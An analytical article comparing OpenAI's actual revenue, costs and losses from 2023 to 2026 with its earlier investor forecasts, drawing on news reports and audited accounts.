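OpenAI beat the forecast by less if "by 2024", the wording Reuters used, meant reaching a pace of $1 billion a year before 2024 began. OpenAI reached that pace in August 2023, about four months early, and by December its revenue was running at $1.6 billion to $2 billion a year.

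### Annualised revenue during 2023

The table converts the annualised figures that news outlets reported for 2023 back into a month's revenue.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | $210 million | $17.5 million |
| August | $1 billion | $83 million |
| Mid-October | $1.3 billion | $108 million |
| December, according to The Information | $1.6 billion | $133 million |
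| December, according to the Financial Times | $2 billion | $167 million |

To earn $1.6 billion in 2023, OpenAI would have needed to average $133 million a month, but it made only about $17 million in January.

The January figure is surprisingly high. OpenAI's monthly revenue had averaged only $2.3 million in 2022, but at the January rate the company would have met its $200 million forecast for 2023 without growing. Sales to developers may have jumped around the turn of the year, or "start of 2023" may include the first weeks of ChatGPT subscriptions. Epoch AI may also have derived the number from a New York Times report, quoted by Willison (2024), that monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023. That increase also implies revenue of about $17 million a month at the beginning of 2023.

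The Financial Times figure for December is 25% higher than The Information's. The Information published its figure around 30 December, so it may have used November's revenue. The Financial Times story, which The Irish Times (2024) carried in February, could have used revenue for all of December. But revenue had been growing by about 10% a month that autumn, and a 25% jump in one month would have been unusual, so the outlets' sources may also have counted revenue differently.

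Other outlets mistook the annualised figure for a year's revenue. Fox Business ran the headline *OpenAI raked in over $1.6 billion in revenue this year*, although the article itself called the figure annualised. Telangana Today reported in *OpenAI revenue explodes 700 per cent* (2024), an agency story using data from the website Finbold, that revenue rose from $200 million in 2022 to $1.6 billion in 2023. OpenAI actually took in about $28 million in 2022; the $200 million was its forecast for 2023, and the $1.6 billion was its annualised revenue at the end of 2023. Revenue would have grown eightfold on the mistaken figures, far less than it really did.

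OpenAI's own publicity has led to similar errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* repeated company figures that put revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI describes the $2 billion as annualised revenue at the end of 2023. The two later figures are almost certainly annualised year-end revenue too, because they exceed the audited totals of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025.

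### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI launched its paid version of ChatGPT on 1 February 2023 at $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) called it a pilot. Subscribers got access to the chatbot at peak times, faster answers and priority access to new features.

OpenAI seems to have introduced the subscription partly to deal with overcrowding. According to GeekWire, the one real reason Altman gave for hurrying in his January texts to Nadella was that "we are just so out of capacity and delivering a bad user experience". Altman was writing to an investor who wanted revenue, so he would have had good reason to mention the forecast if OpenAI had been relying on subscriptions to meet it. A short text message is weak evidence, but it fits the view that subscriptions were not central to the plan.

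Subscriptions sold better than OpenAI had expected, according to SiliconANGLE. Taylor reported that by August the company's revenue was ahead of the figures it had given shareholders. The New York Times, which saw OpenAI's financial documents in September 2024, reported that ChatGPT brought in $700 million in 2023 and was expected to bring in $2.7 billion in 2024. Subtracting the $700 million from the $1 billion total for 2023 leaves an estimated $300 million for the rest of the business.

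| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $700 million | $2.7 billion |
| Other business | about $300 million | $1 billion |
| Total | about $1 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2022 forecast for the whole company | $200 million | $1 billion |

At $20 a month, about 3.2 million people would have to pay from February to December to produce $700 million. The actual number of individual subscribers was probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT to businesses at the end of August.

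Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have modestly beaten the forecast in 2023 and barely met it in 2024. The simplest explanation is that the company predicted sales of its existing products fairly well and did not expect millions of people to subscribe to a chatbot.

Altman's remark that he had expected a tenth of the attention supports this, because he said the same about the number of users, according to Tech Monitor. In that January 2023 interview, transcribed in hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, he explained that developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and he had thought one of them would build a chatbot with it. If ChatGPT had brought in a tenth of its actual revenue and the rest of the business had earned the same amount, OpenAI would have earned about $370 million in 2023 and $1.27 billion in 2024. Both totals are much closer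 to the forecast than OpenAI's actual revenue was.

The forecast may still have included mass subscriptions. ChatGPT's fame also brought in business customers, so OpenAI might have forecast less revenue from businesses than it earned and some revenue from subscribers, and the two errors could have cancelled out. For example, $800 million from businesses and $200 million from about 830,000 subscribers would also have come to $1 billion.

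It is unclear whether the forecast counted Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's software, which also complicates the comparison. Microsoft had 18,000 customers buying the software through Azure by October 2023, according to The News International's *OpenAI on track to hit $2 billion revenue milestone as growth rockets*, and OpenAI received a share of the proceeds.

The product figures are also less certain than the totals. The 2024 split is what OpenAI expected with three months of the year left. The audited accounts confirm the total, but the published figures don't break it down by product. The 2023 estimate for revenue from outside ChatGPT depends heavily on the unaudited total. If OpenAI took in $860 million that year, only $160 million came from outside ChatGPT, which is less than the forecast.

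### Costs and losses

The 2022 fundraising documents did not project costs, so OpenAI's spending can't be compared with a forecast. Its audited accounts show that it spent $3.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
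| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

In 2024, OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion more than its cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of providing what customers buy and is largely computing for OpenAI. Research and development alone cost more than twice the year's revenue. OpenAI could probably have reduced its losses substantially by training fewer new models, although it might also have lost customers to rivals.

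Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI's revenue grew about 130-fold and its spending about 23-fold. Its operating loss still grew about 17-fold, because it already spent far more than it earned in 2022. These comparisons are approximate because the 2022 costs exclude employee stock options, which audited costs normally include.

Zitron also reports a 2024 net loss "attributable to the company" of $5.09 billion, much smaller than the $8.78 billion operating loss. Interest and other financial items raised the operating loss to a net loss of $8.84 billion, of which $3.74 billion was attributed to "noncontrolling members capital". Zitron wrote that it was unclear what this meant or how OpenAI had removed $3.74 billion in costs.

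The $3.74 billion was probably the share of the loss that fell to investors and employees, who held stakes in the for-profit arm that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. Under ordinary group accounting, a parent organisation includes all of a subsidiary's revenue and costs in its accounts, even if outsiders own part of it, and then divides the profit or loss between itself and those owners. If that explanation is right, OpenAI still spent the money, and the operating loss of $8.78 billion is the better measure of how the business performed.

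The $5.09 billion figure is also easy to confuse with an earlier estimate. In September 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year, a number CNBC confirmed in a report carried by NBC New York. That estimate excluded shares and options given to staff, while the audited figure excludes the part of the loss borne by outside owners. The two numbers are close largely by coincidence, so the accounts do not show that OpenAI predicted its loss accurately.

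The gap between measures was even wider in 2025, when Zitron put the net loss attributable to OpenAI at $38.53 billion, far above the operating loss. OpenAI restructured that year, and most of the difference came from a $41.55 billion accounting charge that reflected changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, not the cost of running the business.

### Later revenue forecasts

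OpenAI's later forecasts were also too low, but by much less. In 2024, the company told investors it expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $25.6 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*.

OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025, 13% more than it had forecast in its 2024 presentation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives an internal target of $10 billion, which would make the margin 31%. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that revenue beat OpenAI's forecast by only $100 million, presumably because the company had raised that forecast during the year. The 2024 presentation is the fairest comparison with the 2022 forecast because OpenAI showed it to investors before 2025 began.

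OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The nine-month total of $22.4 billion was only $3.2 billion short of the forecast for the whole year.

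OpenAI has probably already passed the $25.6 billion in 2026 revenue that it forecast to investors in 2024. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, or $4.2 billion a month. If it keeps up that pace through December, it will take in about $35 billion in 2026, more than a third above the forecast. But annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's more recent internal expectations.

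The $35 billion estimate depends on how OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue, which it declined to explain to Forlini. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method that combines income from active subscriptions with projected customer usage based on recent data. This method is looser than multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. In October 2026 the company gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue was growing strongly at the time, so the gap probably came from a change in what OpenAI counted.

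OpenAI has had more trouble predicting its spending. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend $22 billion and lose $9 billion that year. The audited accounts show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, but the comparison is probably unfair. The $9 billion matches OpenAI's forecast at the time for cash burn, which is cash spent minus cash received. Audited costs also include non-cash expenses, such as shares given to staff. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, slightly less than it forecast.

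OpenAI's forecasts of its 2026 cash burn have been much less accurate. Early in 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised the estimate to $17 billion later in 2025 and to $25 billion in early 2026. By December 2026 it expected to burn $45 billion, more than five times the first estimate.
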